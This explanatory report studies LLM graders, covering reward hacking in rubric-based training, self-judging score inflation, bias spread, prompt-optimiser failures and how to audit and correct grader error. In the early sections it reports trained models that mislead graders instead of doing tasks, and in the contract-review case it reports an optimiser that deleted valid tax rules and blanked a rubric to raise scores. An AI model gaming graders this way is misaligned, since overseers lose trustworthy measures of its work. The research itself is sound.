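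Most models trained with the non-reasoning graders eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training grader. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger training graders delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

Models trained against the reasoning graders also scored very highly with gpt-oss-120b, a second, stronger grader used as the independent measure. The researchers discovered only by reading the answers that a model trained from Llama-3.1-8B consistently used a trick to mislead graders instead of doing the task. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against the trick, but it still gave high scores. The independent measure failed because it had the same weakness as the first grader, which fits the correlated errors described earlier.

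A conventional accuracy test would not have predicted these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a non-reasoning grader with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning grader with 4 billion scored 85.9. Yet gpt-oss-120b rated the models trained with the reasoning grader far higher.

The training grader can also be closed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on medical and science questions with rewards from GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive closed model that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models from different companies check the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so the model was increasingly learning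 how to get credit it had not earned.

The scores GPT-4o-mini gave peaked at or near the end of training, so a developer who watched only those scores would have had no reason to stop earlier. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, so a better grader reduced the problem a great deal but did not remove it.

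A better grader also couldn't correct the rubric's flaws. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised faults. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger grader, the frontier models preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 86% of prompts when they graded with the rubric. When they compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate.

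Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They had the trained model answer with the rubric visible, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers with the rubric hidden. That likelihood stopped rising at about the time the frontier models' scores peaked. The calculation uses only the trained model's probabilities, so developers can do it even when the grader is closed.

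*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) reports a much larger gap between scores and true accuracy. Qwen3-4B answered primary-school maths questions, judged its own answers without a reference solution, and trained on the ones it accepted. After two rounds, its pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%.

The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy follows from the two kinds of wrong verdict:

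gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers passed − accuracy × share of right answers failed

The gap can therefore never exceed the share of wrong answers. That limit was 79 points at the start of this experiment, and the gap reached 73.5. Zhou had deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning. In a run where the model could reason and began at 84% accuracy, the gap was under 9 points. The extreme result applies to models working near the limit of their ability, which are the models developers are most likely to want to train further.

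Other graders also accepted many of the wrong answers. A 14-billion-parameter version of the model accepted 77%, and a panel of three models from different families unanimously accepted 55%. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate became inflated in only three of five runs and did not rise significantly in the other two.

### Which traits spread, and how soon

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known weaknesses in their grader, whereas nobody knew the grader's weaknesses beforehand in the experiments above. Their grader gave a bonus to answers with a chosen trait, such as self-praise or a particular format, and they recorded the score with and without the bonus. They tried four traits on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight settings, the model learned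 to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps. In the other two it never did, perhaps because the traits were so rare in those tasks that the model hardly came across them.

Traits that tended to accompany good answers early in training spread sooner, and those that tended to accompany bad answers took longest to spread. This makes problems harder to spot early, because a trait that usually comes with good work looks harmless at first.

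OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal that favoured creature words, used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI does not describe the signal as a language-model grader, but the error spread in the same way. Mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, and training spread the habit to other modes.

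OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and employees noticed as soon as they began testing it. The habit was easy to spot because goblins are out of place in a programming tool. A slight preference for confident answers could have carried over to GPT-5.5 in the same way without anyone noticing.

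### Noise, wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the first condition. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, which a program can check perfectly, and added errors to the checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic rejection of right answers also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejections. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese.

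Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage to the model. The researchers made the checker accept any answer that contained a certain keyword. The model ended up getting 64.3% of the sums right with one keyword and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. The second keyword tended to appear when the model wrote mock program code and invented its output, so rewarding the keyword also rewarded this bad habit.

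The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how well training went. In one test, the checker accepted near misses above and below the right answer. When the researchers had it accept near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at first, but training went worse.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) mainly tested errors that the researchers redrew each time the model met a question, and it notes that these do not represent persistent blind spots. With up to 15% of the rewards flipped for whole groups of answers, the best result stayed within 2 points of training without errors, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. When the same experiment used a real model with 4 billion parameters as the checker, the best reward was 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a checker with 30 billion.

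Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's harm depends more on whether the trained model can find and repeat it than on how often it occurs. Random errors can still be harmful. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although a Qwen model lost little performance with 40% flipped. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family and most of the tasks were mathematical.

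A trait can also spread when the grader doesn't favour it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model that tended to use the word "AI" in its better answers but not in its worse ones. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers, and when two had similar content, it preferred the one without the word 79% of the time.

The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers during training. The rankings recorded which answer won but not why, so the reward model learned to favour the word "AI" as well as quality. Training then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. Four other reward models that did not favour the word also made it more common when used to pick the best of several answers, because the better answers contained it. When answers with and without the word were equally good, the word did not become more common.

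A grader may therefore pass a bias test, showing no preference for a trait in carefully matched pairs, and still help to spread that trait if the model being trained tends to combine it with good work. The researchers created that combination on purpose in this experiment, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

### What an independent measure changes

The third condition is the easiest to test, because researchers can replace the grader with a reliable check and change nothing else. When Zhou based rewards on exact matches with the right answer instead of the model's own verdicts, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The inflation therefore came from the grader rather than the training method.

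A complete answer key is rarely available, so it matters how little perfect checking is enough. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this at one step in ten mostly solved the problem when the faulty checker alone had made the model stop improving too early, but they had to do it at every other step when the faulty checker had made the model collapse. In most cases the model kept the trait that the faulty checker rewarded and combined it with correct work, much as a neutral trait persists in the toy model.

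Which cases someone checks also matters. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained on its own majority answers. Reference labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose particular problems to label, but not when they picked them at random.

Some independence can come from the grader itself. Zhou had the same model solve each problem before it could use the answer it was grading, and accept that answer only if the two matched. The model then passed about 1% of wrong answers, and the method prevented the inflation when used as a training reward. But it requires a grader that can solve the problem and a question with one checkable answer. On programming tasks, the smallest model became a worse judge when it had to commit to a solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

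Hahm and colleagues provide the best evidence that entrenchment can weaken without a targeted correction. They repeated their experiment for five rounds. After each round they had GPT-4.1 rank the best trained model's answers to 2,560 new prompts, added these rankings to the earlier ones, trained a new reward model, and started again from the original language model. The word "AI" spread about as fast in rounds two and three as in round one, more slowly in round four, and much more slowly in round five.

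By then nearly all the new answers contained the word, so the new rankings compared answers that both had it and did not strengthen the reward model's preference for it. The bias grew more slowly in round five, but the answers also gained quality more slowly. Frequent retraining on fresh labels can evidently slow a bias that nobody has identified, but here it did so only after the word had spread through the model's answers in the earlier rounds.

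### Rankings and choices

Selecting outputs with a grader can produce misleading scores even without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems, then used the same model as a grader to choose among them. The grader's pass rate exceeded the share of solutions that passed the real tests by 20 percentage points with a single solution per problem, and by 59 points when the grader chose from 16. The share that passed the real tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the grader would pass.

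Choosing among models by a grader's scores has the same weakness, although this experiment compared only answers. The buyer then uses only the chosen model and never sees what the others would have written. The buyer can find out whether the choice was right by occasionally giving a rejected model real work.

Published rankings spread an error further, because people who have never used the grader rely on them. Liu and colleagues entered the Llama model that had learned to mislead graders in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Although GPT-4.1 had played no part in training the model, the model scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%).

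The planted biases gave a milder example. Wang and colleagues trained a model with a bonus for self-praise, and it scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, while the same model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, however, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, so a reader of that ranking would have picked the model that followed instructions less well. Other developers could plausibly then copy such a model or train on its answers, but neither experiment tested this.

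### Automatic prompt revision

An error can also become entrenched in a prompt, even if no model's weights change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) describes several months of running a system that rewrote prompts automatically, mostly for reviewing contracts. An AI agent reviewed a clause, and a grader compared the review with a human reviewer's decision. A second model, the optimiser, then rewrote the agent's prompt to fix its failures, and the system kept the new prompt if the score did not fall.

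In one case, the agent reviewed an agreement that lacked compulsory tax clauses. The reference label marked the agreement as compliant because a bug in the software that imported the human reviews had reversed some of the decisions. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the grader followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser treated the correct report as an error and deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The agent's score went up because the agent had stopped checking for a real legal problem.

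The grader had followed its prompt. The mistake was in the reference label, which is supposed to be an independent measure but still needs to be checked. Someone could have found the mistake by reading either the labels or the prompt. The import software had used its default even where a reviewer's written comment said that a clause broke the rules, and a lawyer comparing the old and new prompts would have noticed that the tax rules had been deleted.

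Two other cases in the report involved no wrong label. In one, the optimiser filled the agent's explanations with terms that the grader favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. In the other, the optimiser was revising the prompt for a grader of computer code and replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader's replies no longer contained any scores, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 each time. This default happened to be closer to the human average than the original scores were, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system promoted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught it.

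Wahi's system now applies fixed checks that no model's approval can override. Over about fifty rounds of revision, such checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. This field report covers one group of systems with between 9 and 100 test cases each, so it can't be used to estimate how often errors like these occur elsewhere, but it shows that each step is possible in commercial use with a closed model.

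### Data filtering and decisions about people

There is good evidence that LLM graders' verdicts are used to filter data, but little evidence on whether their biases spread. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the makers of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text for training, had a Llama model rate the educational value of sample documents. They then trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to decide which documents to keep. Models trained on the filtered data did better on standard knowledge tests, so the ratings were useful overall.

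The same ratings could still have been biased. If the Llama model rated plain or informal explanations too low, for example, the classifier would have learned to discard them, and every model trained on the collection would have had fewer of them in its training data. The loss wouldn't necessarily show up in scores on the knowledge tests. To find it, people would have to rate a sample of the discarded documents, which is possible only while those documents still exist.

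The claim that errors become entrenched when graders judge people rests on argument. An employer who rejects an applicant on a grader's advice never sees that applicant do the job, so a wrong rejection leaves no evidence, whereas a wrong acceptance can show up in the employee's poor work. In model training, by contrast, wrong acceptances do the lasting damage, and the model can often learn despite wrong rejections. In schools, a pupil placed in a lower set because of a mistakenly low mark gets easier work, and the next year's marks may then seem to confirm the placement. If the school later uses those marks as reference labels for a new grader, the old error becomes part of the standard for that grader.

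The people affected are the most likely to notice an error, but each of them sees only one verdict. A pupil may see that a mark looks wrong but can't tell whether the grader treats all similar essays that way. To find out, someone has to collect the complaints, have a person re-mark the work, and look for a pattern. The hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues showed that firms using similar models can repeatedly turn away the same applicants, but it covered only one round of interviews and did not follow the applicants afterwards.

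## Auditing a grader against human judgement

An audit looks for patterns in a grader's errors. It uses an audit sample, a set of verdicts drawn by a known rule and given reference labels.

1. State what the scores will decide.
2. Write the labelling standard, the rules for what earns a pass or a given score.
3. Draw the sample.
4. Have someone label it without seeing the verdicts.
5. Have a second person label part of it independently.
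6. Settle their disagreements, and repair the standard where it caused them.
7. Compare labels with verdicts, counting wrongful passes and wrongful fails separately, for each group of writers.

The order matters because a teacher who writes the standard after reading the verdicts may bend it to fit them.

### The decision and the standard

The decision the scores are used for determines which errors matter. A grader that takes 100 points off every essay still ranks the essays correctly, so it could pick a prizewinner, but it will fail many pupils at a fixed pass mark. When Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 to the Brazilian essays, 56% of them passed on their human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite, and 1% did the reverse. A school should also decide in advance what error rate would make it stop using the grader, since almost any rate can seem tolerable once the system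 is running.

The labelling standard has to be specific enough for two people to apply it the same way. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, removed about 6% of the grading criteria they had collected as ambiguous or unverifiable. One kind required the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. The graders they tested often accepted work that met only part of a criterion, or added requirements that were not in it. For the coat question, the standard should therefore specify whether $75 without working passes, and whether a sound method with a slip in the subtraction does. The grader's prompt should contain the same rules, because otherwise the audit partly measures the difference between two rubrics.

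### Drawing the sample

| Sampling rule | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Estimating the error rate over all verdicts | Rare errors and small groups, unless the sample is large |
| Stratified (a set number from each group) | Estimating error rates within groups, and overall after reweighting | Differences between groups that nobody thought to separate |
| Disagreements between graders | Finding many errors with few labels | Errors that the graders share |
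| Complaints | Finding kinds of error nobody expected | Errors that nobody contests |

Suppose the grader has passed 9,000 of 10,000 answers and failed 1,000. A random sample of 400 would contain only about 40 fails. The school instead draws 200 passes and 200 fails, and the teacher finds that 10 of the passes should have failed and 40 of the fails should have passed. That is 50 errors in 400 verdicts, or 12.5%, but fails make up half of the sample and only a tenth of all verdicts. Reweighting multiplies each group's error rate by that group's true share:

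error rate = 0.9 × 10/200 + 0.1 × 40/200 = 4.5% + 2% = 6.5%

Sensitivity and specificity need the same correction. Each labelled pass stands for 45 answers and each labelled fail for 5.

| | Labelled sample | Estimate for all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passes | 190 | 8,550 |
| Wrongful passes | 10 | 450 |
| Correct fails | 160 | 800 |
| Wrongful fails | 40 | 200 |

The estimated sensitivity is 8,550/8,750, or 98%, and the specificity is 800/1,250, or 64%. The raw counts would give 83% and 94%, and the school would mistake its lenient grader for a strict one. The even split gives a slightly less precise estimate of the overall error rate than a random sample of 400 would (a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 1.2), but it includes five times as many of the grader's fails.

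Labelling only the cases where two graders disagree finds errors quickly, but it misses the errors they share. Peng and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that the models' errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding tasks. That is still more than chance would produce. If overlap means shared errors divided by all the errors that either grader made, two graders with independent error rates of 8% would overlap by about 4%. To find shared errors too, the school can label a random sample of the agreements, then reweight the two samples as a stratified sample.

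Complaints are a misleading guide to whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. A pupil whom the grader wrongly failed has a reason to object, while a pupil who passed with a false argument has none and probably doesn't know it was false. If 30% of the wrongly failed pupils in the example complain, and 1% of the wrongly passed, the school receives about 60 complaints about wrongful fails and 4 or 5 about wrongful passes. The grader then looks too strict, although wrongful passes are more than twice as common as wrongful fails. A more lenient rubric would add to the wrongful passes. Complaints also depend on who has the time and confidence to make them, so a group that rarely complains may still be getting unfair marks.

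### How many verdicts to label

If an error affects a share r of verdicts, a random sample of n verdicts misses it completely with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the sample size that will show the error at least once with 95% probability:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

| Share of verdicts with the error | Verdicts to label |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

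The formula also works in reverse. A school that labels 149 verdicts and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 2%. This limit applies only to the group the sample was drawn from. To see an error that affects 2% of second-language writers, the school needs 149 verdicts on their work. If they wrote a tenth of the answers, a random sample of all answers would need about 1,490 verdicts to include that many.

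Estimating the grader's error rate takes more labels than finding a single error. Three errors in 149 verdicts suggest a rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.8%. Narrowing it to one percentage point either way takes about 750 verdicts (1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01²), and half a point takes four times as many. Comparing groups also takes more labels. If the grader errs on 2% of one group's work and 4% of another's, the school needs roughly 1,100 verdicts from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

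### Labelling the work

Labellers should not see the grader's score or explanation, because people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, described in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 guessed that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations' members, while people who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%. A labeller who has just read "Pass, the reasoning is clear" will probably agree with the grader too often, and the audit will overstate the grader's accuracy.

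Peng and colleagues provide an example of careful labelling. They wanted to know whether 2,458 pieces of work by AI systems each met a particular criterion. They gave several professional teams a trial set, chose the most accurate team for each type of work, trained it further and revised the guideline where the trial had produced errors. The hired labellers and an internal group then labelled everything independently and agreed on 90.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for agreement by chance, which these results imply was about 50%:

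kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.904 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.808

The researchers settled the remaining cases by going back to the evidence. The work took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item. A school could have the second teacher label only a random fifth of the sample, which is enough to reveal a vague standard.

Mistakes in the labels matter more as graders improve. If the grader is wrong on 2% of cases and the teacher, independently, on 5%, the two differ on nearly 7% of cases, and most of those mismatches are the teacher's mistakes. Rechecking the mismatches keeps the teacher's mistakes from being counted as the grader's. But a school that rechecks only the mismatches will underestimate the grader's error rate, because it misses cases where both made the same mistake. So the school should also recheck a random sample of the matches.

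### Disagreement and shifting standards

Some disagreements remain after both labellers have explained their reasons. Two good teachers may differ over whether a correct price with a clumsy explanation deserves a pass. If the school kept only one label, it would count a defensible verdict as an error. It should keep both and report how often the grader agrees with each teacher, alongside how often the teachers agree with each other.

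Comparing a grader with human labellers can change how its accuracy is interpreted. Peng and colleagues scored graders by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The best grader reached 94.7% on research reports, and the best on coding tasks reached 89.4%. Human labellers averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the same final labels, so the best graders were about as accurate as the average labeller. The researchers had already removed ambiguous criteria, so both people and graders would probably do worse on everyday work.

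Standards also shift while people label. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes an earlier finding, called criteria drift, that people need criteria to grade work but grading leads them to change those criteria. A teacher may notice only at the fortieth answer that some pupils reach $75 by a wrong method. If she starts failing them, she has to recheck the first 39. It takes less work to find such cases in a trial set and settle the standard before labelling the real sample.

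*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) measured a shift in how people rated research ideas across two waves. An unchanged idea scored 0.44 points higher in the second wave. New AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first, which would have looked like progress without the unchanged idea for comparison. An auditor can check for the same drift by shuffling the sample and repeating some early items later.

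### What agreement statistics hide

Audits often report a correlation or an agreement score, and both can look acceptable even when the marks are far off. In Sunkavalli's audit, the twelve graders' correlations with the human scores all lay between .47 and .56. On a 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human marks on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, but Claude had the slightly higher correlation (.53 against .50). Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so subtracting 189 points from every essay's score would not change it.

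Quadratic weighted kappa, a common statistic for essay scores, penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so it can be high even when small errors are frequent. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports that GPT-5 matched the human score for reading comprehension exactly on only 40.6% of essays, but its weighted kappa was 0.785, above the conventional threshold of 0.70.

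The audit should therefore also report the average difference from the human scores, with its sign. Results from other settings are a poor guide to whether a grader will be too strict or too lenient. Eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve graders marked the Brazilian essays below the human scores, whereas Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study with the opposite result. Peng and colleagues found that even one model, GPT-5.4, was too strict on coding tasks, where it treated optional conditions as requirements, and too permissive on research reports.

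Severity can also vary with essay quality. Sunkavalli's graders scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Regression to the mean would produce part of this pattern even with a fair grader. Human marks contain errors, so the essays with the highest marks include some that the human overrated. If the human gave 800 to an essay worth 700, a grader that correctly gives it 700 looks 100 points too harsh. At the bottom of the scale, the same effect makes a fair grader look too generous.

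To separate the two explanations, Sunkavalli used the English essays, which two trained raters had marked. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by quality using the first rater's marks, then judged the graders against the second rater's marks. That way, if the first rater overrated an essay, the second was not especially likely to overrate it too. As a check, Sunkavalli also compared the two raters with each other in the same way.

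The pattern held on two of the four essay sets, where all eleven graders became harsher as essay quality rose and the human raters did not. It was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth. The Brazilian figures therefore probably exaggerate the effect, but it is real for some kinds of essay. Where it occurs, adding the same number of points to every score will not correct the grader.

### Controlled-change tests

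Comparing a grader's verdicts with human labels shows that it errs, but often not why. In a controlled-change test, the auditor changes one thing that should not affect the verdict, keeps everything else the same, and reruns the grader on the work.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) made twelve kinds of change to pairs of answers with known human preferences, and counted how many of a grader's correct verdicts became wrong. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten graders score sets of story ideas, labelling each set as the grader's own or another model's. Kapetanovic and colleagues told graders that an answer was a revision and showed them an invented low score for the earlier attempt.

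| Change | How to make it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Present the two answers the other way round | Zhou and colleagues: 9.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, and 45.8% of Qwen3-8B's |
| Length | Make the worse answer longer without improving it | Zhou and colleagues: 11.2% and 41.2% for the same two models |
| Author label | Call the work "your own" or another model's | Chae and colleagues: scores 0.29 to 0.57 points higher with "your own", on a 7-point scale |
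| Earlier score | Show a low score for a previous attempt | Kapetanovic and colleagues: Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted 22 percentage points fewer answers, and GPT-4.1 14 points fewer |
| Rubric wording | Rewrite the rubric without changing its meaning | Sunkavalli: the graders' order of severity held up well in Portuguese (rank correlation .89) but poorly in English (.56) |

The author label had the same effect whether or not it was true. Seven of the eight graders that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested gave lower scores when the prompt included the invented score, though for two of them the drop was tiny. In a single-model test, telling the grader to disregard the earlier score did not remove the effect. The test used only 20 texts, so the exact figures may not carry over to other work, but a school that regrades a revised essay can easily leave the old mark out of the prompt.

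Some verdicts change by chance, so the auditor should count changes in both directions. Across all twelve tests, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong and 291 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1,087 changes for the worse and 118 for the better, and its accuracy fell by over 21 points. Grading the unchanged version twice shows how many verdicts change by chance.

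*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found a similar difference between instability and bias. When answers were presented in Chinese or a mixture of Chinese and English, four graders changed 10.7% to 14.4% of the preferences they had expressed when the answers were in English. But when the graders compared an answer with its translation, they mostly called a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often than the English one.

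A grader that is accurate on ordinary work may still change its verdicts in response to these changes. Two of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested were each right on about 83% of unchanged pairs, but the changes overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's. An audit also needs to measure the direction of a bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) found that a well-configured grader can mark answers down for features that are thought to raise marks, such as appeals to authority.

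The auditor must also check that a change doesn't affect the quality of the work. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recheck the rewritten pairs and kept only those where it still agreed with the human preference, which reduced the length test from 500 pairs to 291. This removed faulty rewrites, but it would also have removed pairs where the extra length biased Gemini's judgement. The test may therefore understate the bias of models that share Gemini's weaknesses. A teacher with a few dozen essays can do this check by hand.

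The prompt is worth testing separately. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) identifies three further influences on scores: the order of the rubric's levels, the labels used for the scores, and the score attached to a reference answer.

A grader that gave every essay the same score would be unaffected by any of these changes, so the auditor also needs changes that should affect the verdict. *BabelJudge* (2026) takes a good answer, damages it in a known way, and checks whether the grader prefers the original, presenting the pair in both orders. This test needs no human labels, although deliberate damage may be easier to spot than the mistakes pupils make.

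### Unequal errors between groups

To check whether a grader treats two groups equally, an auditor can compare its scores for essays from each group that received the same human score, or rewrite one essay in different styles and compare the grader's scores for the versions. A gap between the groups' average marks does not show unequal grading, because the groups may have written work of different quality.

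*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used the first method on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The grader was a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3, an open model. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the grader scored native speakers of German, French, Italian or Spanish 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale than native speakers of Japanese, Korean or Chinese.

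The overall agreement rates hid this. The grader chose the same band as the humans for 76.5% of German speakers' essays and 79.1% of Japanese speakers'. But among essays that the humans had placed in the high band, it marked down 14% of those by German speakers and 48% of those by Japanese speakers. In the medium band it was much more accurate for Japanese speakers than for German speakers, so the differences largely cancelled out overall.

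Gayed gives two possible explanations. The grader's scores may depend on features of writing that vary with first language and that the rubric does not mention. Or the bands may be so broad that German speakers' essays were better than others in the same band, in which case the grader's scores reflect a real difference that the bands do not record. The public data contain only the bands, so Gayed cannot tell which explanation is correct. An auditor who plans to compare groups should therefore keep the raters' original scores.

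Auditors can test whether a grader penalises style by rewriting an answer in a different style while keeping its content the same. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 correct answers in standard English and rewrote each one with grammar errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. They told two open models to judge only content and ignore style. On essays, the non-native versions still lost 1.35 points out of 10 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.90 with Qwen 2.5 72B, and the informal versions lost 1.90 and 1.20. In mathematics and programming, most differences were small and not statistically significant. The essay result rests on 20 questions, and slang may make an argument less precise as well as less formal, but telling a grader to ignore style evidently does not ensure that it will.

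The evidence on closed graders is mixed. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored American school essays and, in separate sessions, guessed whether the writers were native speakers of English. On some topics, its scoring error for non-native writers was larger when it had guessed correctly. This does not prove that recognition caused the error, since the essays that are easiest to recognise may also contain the most unusual English. The samples were also small, as five of the six topics had at most 60 non-native writers each.

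In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) had the same model score about 5,200 essays. They found no practically significant gap between English learners and other pupils, and the model's average for each group was close to the human average. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) also found little difference in error by race or age for most of the eight closed and open graders it compared, with gaps of up to 5% on two types of essay. All of these essay studies used models that are now at least a year old, so a school with a newer grader has to measure the gap itself.

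A grader can also mark one group further below human raters than others without reacting to that group's style. Burleigh and colleagues found that GPT-4o bunched its scores in the middle and never gave the top mark of 6. In an earlier study by the testing company ETS, GPT-4o marked Asian American students 1.1 points below human raters and other groups about 0.9 points below, according to NextShark's *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading*. The human raters gave 732 top marks and GPT-4o gave only three, according to The Hechinger Report. Asian American students had the highest scores, so giving few top marks would have lowered their scores the most. An auditor who finds a gap between groups should check whether it persists among essays with the same human score.

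There is more evidence on which dialect models prefer to write in than on how they grade dialects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models preferred to continue African American English text in Standard American English, which makes a grading bias plausible but does not demonstrate one. A school can test for this bias with versions of the same essay in both dialects, but a speaker of African American English should check them. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), an annotator checked such translations for changed meaning, unnatural phrasing and stereotypes. As that title indicates, the result can depend on how a test signals group membership, so one kind of cue is not enough.

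Graders can also score the same content differently depending on its language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), scores differed across languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew versions scored highest, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest.

Comparing a grader with human labels cannot reveal a bias that both share. Burleigh and colleagues found that GPT-4o, like the human raters, gave Black pupils lower scores than Asian pupils. They could not tell whether the gap reflected differences in the essays or bias in the ratings. Testing the grader on rewritten essays can help because the test does not use human labels as the standard. The school can also give these essays to its own teachers, showing each teacher only one version of an essay, to check whether the human labels share the grader's bias.

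## Correcting scores for known grader error

After an audit measures how often a grader errs, we can correct the grader's totals even though it keeps making the same mistakes. The correction uses the measured error rates and the share of answers the grader passed to estimate the share that would have passed by the reference labels.

Suppose a school is testing an AI tutor on arithmetic. The tutor answers 1,000 questions, and the grader passes 70% of the answers. The teacher also has 200 labelled answers from an earlier trial of the same tutor, 100 good and 100 bad. The grader passes 90 of the good ones and fails 70 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.70.

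### Working back from the pass rate

The passes consist of good answers that the grader rightly passed and bad answers that it wrongly passed:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true pass rate gives

observed pass rate = true pass rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true pass rate gives

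true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

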